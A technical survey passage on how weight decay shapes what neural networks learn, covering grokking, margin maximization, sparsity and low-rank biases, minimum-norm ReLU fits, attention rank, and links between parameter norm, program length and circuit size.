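The slide can build features because the layers share the cost of a fit. Musat made this explicit for a two-layer network by assuming that the output layer always adapts at once to the hidden layer. Let H hold the hidden units' activations on the training examples, and let Y hold the targets. With more hidden units than examples, the smallest output weights that fit the data have squared norm tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first-layer weights W₁ then move so as to reduce

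‖W₁‖² + tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y).

The second term is small when the hidden layer computes features that let small output weights produce the targets. Weight decay on the output layer therefore pushes the first layer toward such features.

Musat simulated this equation for addition modulo 37, with 512 hidden units and 70% of the pairs for training. The training loss was exactly zero throughout. Test accuracy was no better than guessing for about 500 steps and then rose to 100% by about step 2,000. In this simplified setting, reducing the norm was enough to produce both the delay and the general rule.

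In actual training with decay, a small error remains, and Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, trace feature learning to it. They study homogeneous networks with squared loss, mainly using the neural tangent kernel, K = JJᵀ, which describes how readily small weight changes can change the training outputs. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of outputs across the training set, and its eigenvalue s² measures how easily the network can produce that pattern. In a linear model, K is XXᵀ and never changes.

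If K stayed fixed after the fit, the error left in each pattern, as a fraction of that pattern's share of the targets, would be

aλ/(s² + aλ),

where a is the degree of homogeneity, which equals 2 for a two-layer network. With λ = 0.001, the remaining error is about 0.2% for a pattern with s² = 1 and about 17% for one with s² = 0.01. Decay thus leaves the largest relative errors in the patterns that the current features represent poorly.

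These errors continue to change the features, and with them K. For a two-layer network, Pracher and colleagues follow a single pattern that belongs to the true rule and has size y in the targets. Under simplifying assumptions, its eigenvalue obeys

d(s²)/dt = 2λ[gy/(s² + 2λ) − s²],

where g measures how strongly the remaining error reinforces the pattern. The first term in the brackets is growth driven by the error, and the second is shrinkage by decay. The factor λ in front means that the change takes a time of order 1/λ, or 1/(ηλ) steps, as in the two-phase theorem. The remaining error is proportional to λ, so it takes that long to change the features appreciably.

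Growth stops when s² reaches −λ + √(λ² + gy), which falls as λ rises. If the network cannot generalize until s² reaches some threshold, weight decay above a critical strength prevents generalization, however long training lasts. Even stronger decay prevents the network from fitting the training data at all.

Pracher and colleagues trained an 84 × 90 grid of two-layer networks on addition modulo 23 for 24,000 steps, each with a different combination of learning rate η and weight decay λ. Among the networks that eventually generalized, the step at which test accuracy first reached 10% was proportional to 1/(ηλ), as predicted. Networks with too little decay memorized the data but didn't generalize in the available time, and those with too much decay failed. A 42 × 45 grid of small transformers, which aren't homogeneous, showed similar regions of generalization, memorization and failure, and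 the same 1/(ηλ) timing.

Linear models with fixed features have the same 1/(ηλ) delay, so the timing alone can't confirm the account of feature learning. More direct evidence comes from a network that learned addition modulo 97. Between steps 3,000 and 20,000, its kernel developed increasingly clear periodic patterns of the kind needed for modular addition, although its training accuracy was already saturated for much of that time. The equation for s² is less certain because it treats one pattern in isolation and assumes that g is positive and roughly constant. The researchers also fitted the boundaries between the regions to the observed outcomes instead of predicting them from measured values of s².

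### Classification

A classifier trained with cross-entropy has no zero-loss set to slide along. For homogeneous networks, the counterpart of the minimum-norm solution is the solution of a margin problem:

minimize ½‖w‖², subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example.

A network with normalized margin γ needs a norm of γ^(−1/a) to reach a smallest margin of 1. For two-layer networks with γ = 0.40 and γ = 0.16, the norms are about 1.6 and 2.5. The network with the largest normalized margin therefore needs the smallest norm. Wei and colleagues showed that the minimizer of the penalized loss approaches this network as λ goes to zero. Vanishing decay thus selects a smallest-norm solution in classification too, but the solution must have a smallest margin of at least 1 instead of fitting the data exactly.

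Unlike regression, classification leads toward this problem even without decay. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied gradient flow once the training loss is low enough that every example is classified correctly. With exponential loss, the sum of exp(−margin) over the examples, they define a smoothed normalized margin,

log(1/L(w)) / ‖w‖ᵃ,

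which approaches the ordinary one as the weights grow. They proved that it never decreases and that it rises whenever the direction of the weights changes. The norm goes to infinity, and any direction that the weights approach is that of a stationary point of the margin problem. (Technically, it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum.) The results extend to cross-entropy.

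A stationary point is always the global optimum for a linear classifier, but not necessarily for a deeper network. Suppose the network with two paths has to classify the input (1, 2) as positive, and the first path starts with more than twice the weights of the second. Gradient flow without decay then converges in direction to the solution with squared norm 3, although the minimum is 1.89. The theorem of Wei and colleagues concerns the global minimizer of the penalized loss, while that of Lyu and Li concerns where training goes, so the two don't show that training with and without decay ends at the same network.

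### What decay adds for classifiers

In regression, gradient flow without decay stops at the first perfect fit, and any later movement along the zero-loss set must have another cause, such as decay or gradient noise. In classification, the margin continues to improve without decay, but very slowly. The gradient shrinks as the loss falls, so the norm grows only like (log t)^(1/a). At this rate, a two-layer network trained until t = 1,000 would double its norm at around t = 10¹².

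This affects what remains of the starting weights. If an input feature is zero in every training example, then without decay the first-layer weights attached to it keep their starting values, as in a linear model, and their share of the total norm falls only as the other weights grow. Halving that share would take the same enormous time. With λ = 0.001, decay halves the weights themselves every 693 units of time.

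Lyu and Li saw the slow improvement in a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After 10,000 passes through the data at a constant learning rate, the normalized margin was about 0.00018 and still rising. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012 in the same number of passes, so this method, like weight decay, can speed up the process.

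Wei and colleagues trained two-layer networks with large starting weights on 200 synthetic examples, with and without weight decay. The networks classified all the training examples correctly within 50 steps. After 20,000 steps, those with decay had larger normalized margins and higher test accuracy, averaged over 20 trials. They had also moved farther from their starting weights. Without decay, few hidden units changed which training examples activated them, a sign that the networks had kept most of their random initial features.

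A network that keeps its initial features can need many more examples to learn the same task. Wei and colleagues constructed a classification problem with d input variables, of which only two determine the class and the rest are random. With n examples, the error of the best network under weak decay is at most proportional to √(d/n). Even with as many as d² examples, a method that keeps the network's random initial features and only learns how to combine them has an error above a fixed constant. This compares the best penalized network with a method that never changes its features, so it doesn't bound what training without decay could achieve in unlimited time.

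Wei and colleagues proved that training with weight decay can reach the network with the lowest penalized loss when the network has two layers and infinite width. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof requires smooth activations and a modified form of training that continually replaces a tiny fraction of the hidden units with random new ones. The new units give training a way out of poor solutions, which it lacks in the network with two paths.

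## What a small parameter norm means for the function a network computes

Suppose that training does reach a minimum-norm solution. Its predictions on new inputs then depend on which functions need small weights and which need large ones. The representation cost of a function is the smallest parameter norm with which a given architecture can compute it. Half the squared norm is the most convenient measure:

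R(f) = the smallest ½‖w‖² among all weights w that compute f.

The word "smallest" is necessary in the definition because many weight settings can compute the same function, as in the model w₁w₂x. Ongie and Parhi (2026) point out in *Representation Costs in Data Science* that this is true even for a single ReLU unit, v·max(0, ux), since multiplying u by a positive number and dividing v by the same number does not change the function.

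Weights that minimize the penalized loss always have the smallest norm of any weights that compute the same function, since a larger norm would increase the penalty without lowering the training loss. Minimizing the training loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖² over weights is therefore the same as minimizing the training loss plus λR(f) over functions, where R(f) is half the smallest squared norm of any weights that compute f. Weight decay penalizes functions only through R, which depends on the architecture.

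### Products of weights and sparsity

Consider a model that multiplies its input by m = uv, where u and v are trainable weights. For any u and v,

½(u² + v²) = |uv| + ½(|u| − |v|)².

The last term is zero when u and v have the same size, so the smallest value of ½(u² + v²) for a given product is |m|. A squared penalty on the two factors therefore acts as an absolute-value penalty on their product. Decay also brings the factors closer in size during training, as it did in the model w₁w₂x. Under gradient flow this happens for any loss, because the loss gradient changes u² and v² at the same rate, so only decay affects the difference between them, and decay shrinks it.

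An absolute-value penalty can set a coefficient to exactly zero. The squared penalty (λ/2)m² pushes m toward zero with strength λ|m|, which decreases as m shrinks, while the penalty λ|m| pushes with strength λ at every nonzero m. Suppose the loss for one coefficient is ½(m − y)². The squared penalty moves the best m from y to y/(1 + λ). The absolute-value penalty moves it from y toward zero by λ, or to exactly zero if |y| is at most λ. With λ = 0.1, coefficients of 1 and 0.05 become about 0.91 and 0.045 under the squared penalty, and 0.9 and 0 under the absolute-value penalty.

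The same preference applies among perfect fits. Suppose a model has two features and one training example, with input (1, 2) and target 1. If each coefficient is a single weight, the minimum-norm solution is (0.2, 0.4), which uses both features. If each coefficient is a product of two weights, the minimum-norm solution is (0, 0.5), because its absolute values add up to 0.5, compared with 0.6 for (0.2, 0.4).

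With D factors per coefficient, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives a cost of

(D/2)|m|^(2/D),

again with all factors equal in size. Greater depth strengthens the preference for few nonzero coefficients. The training example 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 shows how much this matters. The coefficients (1, 1, 1) add the three numbers, and (3, 0, 0) triple the first one. Dividing the costs by D/2, which does not affect their ranking, gives:

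| Factors per coefficient | Cost of (1, 1, 1) | Cost of (3, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.25 |

As the number of factors D grows, the penalty approaches the number of nonzero coefficients. The minimum-norm solution adds the numbers when D is 1 but triples one of them when D is 3 or more, and the data don't determine which one.

The starting weights can determine which solution training reaches, because with three factors the mixture (1.5, 1.5, 0) has a penalty of 2.62, more than either (3, 0, 0) or (0, 3, 0). Weight decay can't move the weights across this region of higher penalty, which also trapped the three-layer network with two paths. Ongie and Parhi proved that in ReLU networks with more than two layers and at least two inputs and outputs, the average of two functions can likewise have a higher penalty than either function.

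### Matrices and low rank

Layers usually multiply by matrices, for which the counterpart of the absolute value is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. If W = ABᵀ, the smallest value of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) for a given W is the nuclear norm of W, where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. The weights reach this minimum when the nonzero singular values of both A and B are the square roots of those of W. Because the rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, the nuclear norm favors low rank just as the sum of absolute values favors few nonzero coefficients.

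For example, suppose the training data fix three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix at 1 and leave the fourth, t, free, so the rows are (1, 1) and (1, t). If the network stores the matrix directly, the sum of squares is 3 + t², and the minimum-norm solution has t = 0 and rank 2. If the network stores two factors, the penalty is the nuclear norm, which is √((t − 1)² + 4) for t up to 1 and 1 + t beyond that. This is smallest at t = 1, where the rows are equal and the rank is 1. The same preference for low rank let the model of Boursier and colleagues fill in the missing half of a larger, rank-3 matrix.

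*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) analyzes the effect of a finite λ on a two-layer linear network trained with squared loss on uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. If the best linear map has a singular value s, weight decay reduces it to s − λ, or to zero if s is at most λ. In a single matrix, weight decay would reduce it to s/(1 + λ), which is never zero for positive s. For example, if the best map has singular values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and λ = 0.4, the two-layer network reduces the largest three to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the other two to zero. The single matrix keeps all five above zero, ranging from 0.14 to 0.71.

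When a linear network multiplies D matrices, the smallest squared parameter norm that can produce a given product matrix is proportional to the sum of that matrix's singular values, each raised to the power 2/D. As D grows, this sum approaches the matrix's rank.

### ReLU networks with one input

The product rule also explains what a small norm means for a simple nonlinear network. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, studied ReLU networks with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of unlimited width. In their setting, decay applies to the weights but not the biases.

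Each hidden unit computes v·max(0, ux + b). Its output is flat on one side of the point x = −b/u and has slope uv on the other, so the slope changes by |uv| at this kink. By the product rule, |uv| is also the smallest cost of the unit. Adding up the units gives the total change of slope, ∫|f″(x)|dx, which for a piecewise linear function is the sum of the sizes of its slope changes. The exact formula has one more term:

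R(f) = max(∫|f″(x)|dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|).

The second term, the absolute value of the sum of the two end slopes, is needed because even a straight line can require nonzero weights. The function f(x) = x never changes slope, but the network needs two units to compute it, as max(0, x) − max(0, −x), and the second term is 2. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023) notes that this term matters only with very few data points or extreme slopes. Otherwise, a small norm means that the graph makes few turns or only gentle ones.

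Consider the four points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The straight segments between them have slopes 0, 1 and 2, so the total change of slope is 2, and no fit has a smaller total. Savarese and colleagues proved that connecting the dots always gives a minimum-norm fit, provided the two outer slopes are well chosen, but other fits can have the same norm. Here, connecting the dots takes two units, max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2), each of which changes the slope by 1. The single unit 2·max(0, x − 1.5) also passes through all four points and changes the slope by 2, so it is a minimum-norm fit too. At x = 1.5, the first fit predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 0.

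*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes all the minimum-norm fits for a network that also has an unpenalized linear term. If straight segments connect neighboring data points, the resulting line bends upward at a point where the slope rises and downward where it falls. Between neighboring points with opposite bends, or next to an interior point with no bend, every minimum-norm fit is straight. Between neighboring points that bend the same way, the fit may curve in that direction, within limits set by the segments on either side. In the example, the fit may follow any convex path between x = 1 and x = 2 that stays between the two solutions above.

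Beyond the data, the fit continues the first and last segments as straight lines. The four points lie on the parabola x(x − 1)/2, which reaches 45 at x = 10, but every minimum-norm fit predicts 17 there.

Hanin proved that, within the range of the data, no minimum-norm fit is steeper than the steepest line segment between neighboring data points. If the true function has slopes of at most K and the n training inputs are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the error is at most 2K/n everywhere in that interval. Up to a constant factor, no method can guarantee a smaller error from the same information.

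### Biases and ties

Savarese and colleagues saw such ties in training when they fitted the same 10 points with networks of 20 and 100 hidden units, using λ = 0.00001. Both networks reached the minimum cost of 4.35 but computed visibly different functions.

Applying decay to the biases as well removes the ties. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, showed that, with a free linear term, the cost then becomes

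∫√(1 + x²)|f″(x)|dx.

The factor √(1 + x²) comes from the product rule. The penalty on a unit with weights u and v and bias b is now at least |v|√(u² + b²). This equals the unit's slope change |uv| times √(1 + p²), where p = −b/u is the position of the kink. Because √(1 + p²) curves upward, one kink in the middle has a lower penalty than two smaller ones on either side. In the example, the penalty is 3.61 for the single kink at 1.5 and 3.65 for the two kinks at 1 and 2.

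Boursier and Flammarion proved that when the parameter norm includes the biases, the fit with the smallest norm is unique. It also has the fewest kinks of any fit, as long as the data never bend the same way over six or more consecutive points. When they trained networks of 200 hidden units with λ = 0.001, decay on all parameters gave a function with two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. When the biases were exempt from decay, the function had an extra kink and an almost smooth bend. The difference largely disappeared when the starting weights were small.

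*ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers* (2023) points out a drawback of penalizing biases, which is that the parameter norm needed to represent a function changes when all inputs shift by the same amount. If the four inputs were 100 to 103 instead of 0 to 3, the advantage of the single kink would fall from 0.04 to less than a millionth. An arbitrary choice of scale or origin therefore affects which fit has the smallest norm, as units of measurement do in linear models.

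Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, who note that engineers usually exempt biases from decay, found the same contrast for classifiers. If there are at least three label changes along the input axis, there are generally infinitely many minimum-norm classifiers with free biases and exactly one with penalized biases. (Their result also requires a mild condition on where zero lies among the inputs.)

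They also found that most of the tied minimum-norm classifiers are not limits of training as λ approaches zero. The margin problem requires only a margin of at least 1, but the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as margins grow. For any positive λ, the loss therefore breaks some of the ties in favor of classifiers with larger margins on examples far from a label change.

### More inputs and more layers

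With several inputs, a hidden unit bends the function along a line or plane instead of at a point. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Willett and colleagues, 2019) extends the formula for the smallest parameter norm to this case, using an integral over all such planes.

Adding linear layers to a ReLU network can change which fits to the data need the smallest parameter norm. *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks* (2022) shows that for functions of one input, the added layers only raise the smallest norm needed to represent each function to a power, so the minimum-norm fits stay the same. For functions of several inputs, the ranking changes, and *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers* finds that it shifts toward functions that vary along only a few directions of the input space.

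For deep ReLU networks in general, no comparably simple formula exists, and researchers have related the norm to circuit size and program length instead. Ongie and Parhi do give a limit on steepness. If ‖w‖² is the squared norm of all weights except biases, a network with D layers can't have a slope greater than

(‖w‖²/D)^(D/2).

For the single unit 2·max(0, x − 1.5), with u = v = √2, the bound is 2, which equals the unit's maximum slope. The bound loosens quickly with depth. For example, a network with ten layers, each with a squared norm of 4, could have a slope as large as 1,024.

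### Attention in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain products of weight matrices in every attention layer. An attention head uses the product of its query and key matrices to compute how strongly one token (a word or part of a word) draws on another, and the product of its value and projection matrices to determine what information passes between them. Weight decay on the separate matrices should therefore favor low rank in both products.

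Kobayashi and colleagues proved that this holds even without a perfect fit. Every local minimum of the loss with decay on the factors is also a local minimum of the loss with a nuclear-norm penalty on the product, among products whose rank the factors allow. Under gradient flow, the two penalized losses become equal exponentially fast, so the preference for low rank can take effect long before training converges. For Adam with decoupled decay, they rely mainly on experiments and have a proof only under simplifying assumptions.

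They trained language models with 125 million parameters, varying the decay only in the attention layers. They measured rank as the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95% of the total. Rank fell as decay rose, and was noticeably lower with a decay of 0.1, a common choice for large models, than with no decay. An image-recognition transformer showed the same pattern. In the fully trained 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2, matching rows of the query and key matrices had nearly equal norms, as the theory predicts for a network trained with decay. This shows that decay acted as a nuclear-norm penalty there, but not how much it lowered the rank.

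Later work at a larger scale found a weaker effect. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained language models with up to 4 billion parameters. In their 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models, rank again fell as decay rose, but at the default decay of 0.1 the query-key and value-projection products had nearly the full rank that their factors allow. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but barely affected that of the value-projection product.

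*Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) reports low ranks in several smaller language models, but it uses a different measure, the stable rank. This is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) note in *Spectral Weight Decay* that one dominant singular value can bring the stable rank close to 1 even when many other directions remain active. The two findings are therefore compatible.

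The benefit of lower rank is uncertain. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) notes that the theory linking decay to low-rank attention doesn't extend to performance on new data. Kobayashi and colleagues found that, with a decay of 0.1 in the other layers, raising the attention decay from 0 to 0.1 improved perplexity (a measure of prediction error) only from 11.72 to 11.67, and raising it to 0.25 gave 11.70. Han and colleagues found that models trained with more decay than the default learned new tasks better during fine-tuning, and they conjecture that lower rank contributes. However, they varied decay in the whole network, which also changed the learned representations and the amount of overfitting, so their results can't isolate the effect of rank.

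### The same penalty in different architectures

Networks that can compute exactly the same functions can have different representation costs. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes that many theoretical studies merge the query and key matrices into one. This can leave the set of possible functions unchanged, but it generally replaces the nuclear norm with the sum of squares and so removes the preference for low rank. (In layers followed by normalization, the overall size of the weights has no effect on the output, and the norm means less still.)

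Andriianov and colleagues show that this difference can matter for accuracy. Ordinary decay multiplies all the singular values of a single weight matrix by the same factor, so it doesn't favor low rank. Their method subtracts roughly the same amount from each singular value, which approximates a nuclear-norm penalty. They trained networks on 3,000 images of handwritten digits after replacing 60% of the labels at random. Accuracy on correctly labeled test images was up to 17.8 percentage points higher with their method than with ordinary decay, and the networks memorized fewer wrong labels.

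Changing the architecture can even reverse which solution weight decay favors. In a linear convolutional network, each layer slides a filter across the input. Any pattern of coefficients is a sum of regular waves of different frequencies, and Ongie and Parhi explain that weight decay in such networks favors coefficients made up of few frequencies. The coefficients (1, 1, 1) are constant and contain a single frequency, while (3, 0, 0) contains all three possible frequencies in equal amounts. Suppose a convolutional network with filters as wide as its input is trained on one example, with input (1, 1, 1) and target 3. Its minimum-norm solution has coefficients (1, 1, 1), so it adds the three numbers. If a network instead computes each coefficient as a product of three separate weights, its minimum-norm solution under the same penalty and for the same example triples one number and ignores the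 other two.

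## Parameter norm and program length

In a shallow ReLU network, a small parameter norm means that the function has few or gentle bends. Deep networks can carry out computations with many steps, and a more natural measure of simplicity for these is the length of the shortest program that computes the same function. Recent proofs connect this length to the parameter norm, under conditions that differ considerably from those of ordinary training.

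### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes f. Switching programming languages changes K(f) by at most a constant, because a fixed-length interpreter can translate every program from one language to the other. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues note in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) that no algorithm can compute K exactly, since none can determine in general which programs halt.

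The universal prior, which dates back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work, gives each function f a weight of 2^(−K(f)), so each additional bit in the function's shortest program halves its weight. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows why learning needs some preference of this kind. Its example is an unknown function from the integers 0 to 18 to themselves, with f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. 19¹⁶ functions fit these values, and exactly one in 19 of them gives any particular value at 0, so a learner that weights them all equally has no basis for predicting f(0). The rule f(x) = x predicts 0. The rule f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken modulo 19, fits just as well but predicts 9. If the second rule's shortest program is 20 bits longer than the first's, the universal prior gives the second rule about a millionth of the first's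 weight.

The order would be reversed in a language that has the second rule as a built-in command. When programs are short, the constant in the definition of K can therefore determine which rule has the shorter program. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a universal prior can spread its weight in any way over sequences of a given finite length if the language is chosen suitably. They propose measuring program length relative to the information and tools already at hand, which makes the preference explicit but doesn't remove it.

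### From a network to a program and back

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly until a halting unit switches on. Each pass adds one position of working memory. Because the number of passes has no fixed limit, these networks can compute anything a computer can. Musat also assumes constant precision, meaning that every weight is a whole multiple of a fixed step δ and no larger than a fixed maximum.

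Write s = ‖w‖²/δ² for the squared norm in units of the smallest nonzero weight. Musat proves that the smallest s with which any such network, of whatever size, can compute f is approximately

K(f) / log₂K(f),

in the sense that the ratio of the two tends to 1 as K(f) grows.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Each nonzero weight adds at least 1 to s, so the network has at most s of them. Neurons without any nonzero incoming weight do nothing, and deleting them leaves about s neurons at most. The program then lists the remaining weights. It gives the number of nonzero weights in each row of each matrix, the column of each weight and its value. The columns take log₂s bits per weight. The row counts and values take a number of bits proportional to s, since only large weights need long codes and large weights also add more to s. With a fixed piece of code that simulates the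 network from this list, the program's length is

s log₂s + O(s).

K(f) can't exceed this length, so s must be at least about K(f)/log₂K(f).

The other half turns a program into a network. Musat stores the program in the positions of the nonzero weights within a large, mostly empty matrix, because using one weight for every 1 in the program would take far too many weights. A 4 × 4 grid with two nonzero entries has 120 possible patterns, so two weights can hold almost 7 bits. In larger grids each weight holds more, and the number of bits per weight approaches log₂K as the program grows. A small circuit reads the grid, one entry per pass, and copies the pattern into working memory. A fixed interpreter then decodes the program and runs it. For a b × b grid, the reading circuit needs about 11b additional weights, which become negligible for very long programs.

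### A million-bit program

For a program of a million bits, log₂K is about 20, and the formula gives s ≈ 50,000. The ordinary norm is then about 224δ.

However, a million-bit program is too short for this formula to be accurate. With the grid size used in the proof, about 2,500 × 2,500, Musat's expressions give 375,000 nonzero entries. Counting the possible patterns exactly reduces this to about 146,000, still almost three times the limiting value. Even for a trillion bits, the proof's construction uses about twice the limiting value. The reading circuit can add even more to s, because many of its weights have size 1 instead of δ. If δ = 1/16, it can add up to 5.8 million under the proof's bound. It also needs more than six million passes to read the program, though better designs may exist.

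The theorem also shows only that, among functions that fit the data perfectly, the ratio of the program length of the one with the smallest norm to the shortest program length tends to 1. The difference between the two lengths can still be large. For a million-bit program, a 1% difference is 10,000 bits, which changes the weight in the universal prior by a factor of 2^10,000. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which of two programs of similar length the minimum-norm network will implement.

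Precision matters because the smallest step δ prevents a network from spreading a computation over many tiny weights. If 100 inputs carry the same signal, 100 weights of 0.01 have the same effect as a single weight of 1, but their squared norm is 0.01 instead of 1. Linear models spread their weights in this way. A common 16-bit number format can represent positive values as small as 6 × 10⁻⁸. If δ were that small, a squared norm of 1 would allow about 3 × 10¹⁴ nonzero weights, more than any current network has.

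### Errors on new examples

A short description limits how often a network that fits its training data can be wrong on new examples. A function with error rate e fits n independent examples with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−en). There are at most 2^L functions with descriptions of L bits, so the chance that any of those with error rate e or more fits all the examples is at most 2^L exp(−en). This is tiny once n is well above L/e. With the description length from the first half of the proof, Musat obtains

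error rate < (s log₂s + Cs + ln(1/ε)) / n.

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − ε for every looped transformer that fits the n examples and halts on all inputs, whether or not its norm is the smallest possible. C is a constant. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound, so a large network gets the same guarantee as a small one with the same norm.

For s = 50,000, the first term in the numerator is about 780,000. Ten million training examples would then guarantee an error rate below about 8% plus the contribution of C, but half a million would be too few to guarantee anything. The guarantee applies only to new examples from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't cover out-of-distribution inputs.

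Musat extends the comparison to training that tolerates some errors. The total description length of a function f is K(f) plus the number of bits needed to correct f's predictions on the training data. The function with the smallest total, T, is the most probable one under the universal prior. Minimizing the loss plus λ‖w‖² achieves nearly the same total, provided that λ is close to (log₂ T)/δ². If T is a million bits, the penalty is about 20 bits for each unit of s. With a much smaller λ, the network could increase its norm to memorize noise.

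### Circuits instead of programs

Most networks have a fixed number of layers and no loop. For these, Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates the weights to the size of a circuit, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to approximate a function. Jacot studies ResNets, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. The measure of complexity is a weighted sum of absolute weights, which in its simplest form is

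R = Σᵢ |wᵢ| · ‖∂f/∂wᵢ‖.

Each weight counts in proportion to its size and to how strongly it affects the output. (The theorem itself uses a more complicated measure of the same type.)

The proof again has two halves. To convert a network to a circuit, Jacot removes connections at random, keeping those that contribute more to R with higher probability, and increases the remaining weights to compensate. Up to a constant factor, R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the output within ε of the original. If R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 10,000 connections, regardless of how many the network had. To convert a circuit to a network, Jacot replaces AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum and NOT with a change of sign, each of which takes only a few ReLU units.

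The two halves don't match exactly. Going from a circuit to a network and back can square the number of gates, so if the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, minimizing the measure guarantees only a circuit of about a million gates. The measure also favors functions that change gradually with their input, while a small circuit can compute a function that changes abruptly. The result applies to functions that are hard to approximate, where the number of gates grows faster than 1/ε². It also doesn't directly cover ordinary weight decay, which penalizes a weight whether or not it affects the output.

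Circuit size and program length can favor different functions. A program can run the same instructions a million times, but a circuit without loops needs separate gates for each repetition. Jacot notes that small circuits are a poor guide to tasks whose running time far exceeds their description length. Suppose the true rule scrambles a 64-bit input a million times and returns one bit. If each round takes 100 gates and there is no shortcut, the rule needs 100 million gates. A circuit that memorizes 10,000 examples needs fewer than 700,000 gates, so circuit size favors memorization. Program length favors the true rule, which might take a few hundred bits, over a table of 10,000 answers that look random. A looped network can reuse its weights as a program reuses its instructions, and so can a language model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back.

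### What training finds

Both theorems concern the best possible weights, and neither shows that gradient descent finds them. Weight decay can get stuck at a local minimum of the norm even in a network with two paths and six weights, and the networks in Musat's proof are far more complicated.

Training from a random start can miss a general rule even when the objective scores it much better than the solution training finds, as an experiment by Shaw and colleagues shows. They trained transformers to tell whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. Their objective penalized description length more directly than weight decay does, by rewarding weights that cluster around a few values. From a random start, the network fit the training data perfectly but was right on only 60.4% of out-of-distribution sequences, compared with 56.4% after ordinary training. When training started from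 a solution built by hand, the network was right on 100% of the same sequences, and describing its weights took about 870 bits, against 2.8 million for the network that started at random.

### Probable weights and probable functions

Weight decay also has a probabilistic interpretation. Suppose that, before seeing any data, each weight follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The probability density of a weight setting is then proportional to exp(−‖w‖²/(2σ²)). If the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the data, the most probable weights given the data minimize the loss plus ‖w‖²/(2σ²), which is weight decay with λ = 1/σ².

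The most probable weights differ greatly from a typical draw. With a million weights and σ = 1, the density is highest at zero, but almost every draw has a norm within a few units of 1,000. This happens because vastly more weight settings lie at that distance from zero, enough to offset their lower density.

The most probable weights also need not compute the most probable function. Let f(x) = w²x, and let w be 0 with probability 0.4, 1 or −1 with probability 0.25 each, and 2 or −2 with probability 0.05 each. The most probable weight is 0, but 1 and −1 both give f(x) = x, so the most probable function is f(x) = x, with probability 0.5.

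*Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) treats the continuous case, where densities also depend on how a model uses its weights. If a model multiplies its input by exp(u), and u is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable u is 0, which gives a slope of 1, but the density of the slope itself peaks at about 0.37. Qiu and colleagues show that rewriting a model's parameters can make any setting of them the most probable one. Searching for the most probable function has other problems, including useless solutions with infinite density. In their tests, weight decay was often about as accurate as a practical version of that search.

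### Random networks and simple functions

A link between the smallest norm and program length doesn't imply that random weights favor short programs. Musat studied whether they do for looped transformers with independent random weights, in the limit of infinitely large networks, and found a partly negative answer. If the expected number of nonzero weights goes to infinity, the chance of drawing a network with a norm below any fixed value goes to zero. If the expected number stays finite, almost no network ever produces output, because that requires a unit with both a nonzero incoming weight and a nonzero weight to the output. With d weights, μ of them nonzero on average, the chance that a network ever produces output or halts is at most 2μ²/d. For a million weights and μ = 100, that is 2%. Musat leaves open whether the first case, in which norms are large, could still favor short programs.

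Giving each function a weight that falls exponentially with the smallest s it needs does not fix this either. Roughly 2^(s log₂ s) functions need at most s, and this number grows faster than any exponential in s, so the weights would add up to infinity.

Networks without loops behave differently. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) drew Gaussian weights 100 million times for a ten-layer network with seven binary inputs and a yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible functions. The researchers approximated K by how well a standard compression method shortened the list of 128 outputs. With σ = 1, the probability of a function was roughly 2^(−K). Since the number of functions grows as 2^K, simple and complex functions came up about equally often, whereas nearly all functions chosen uniformly at random are complex.

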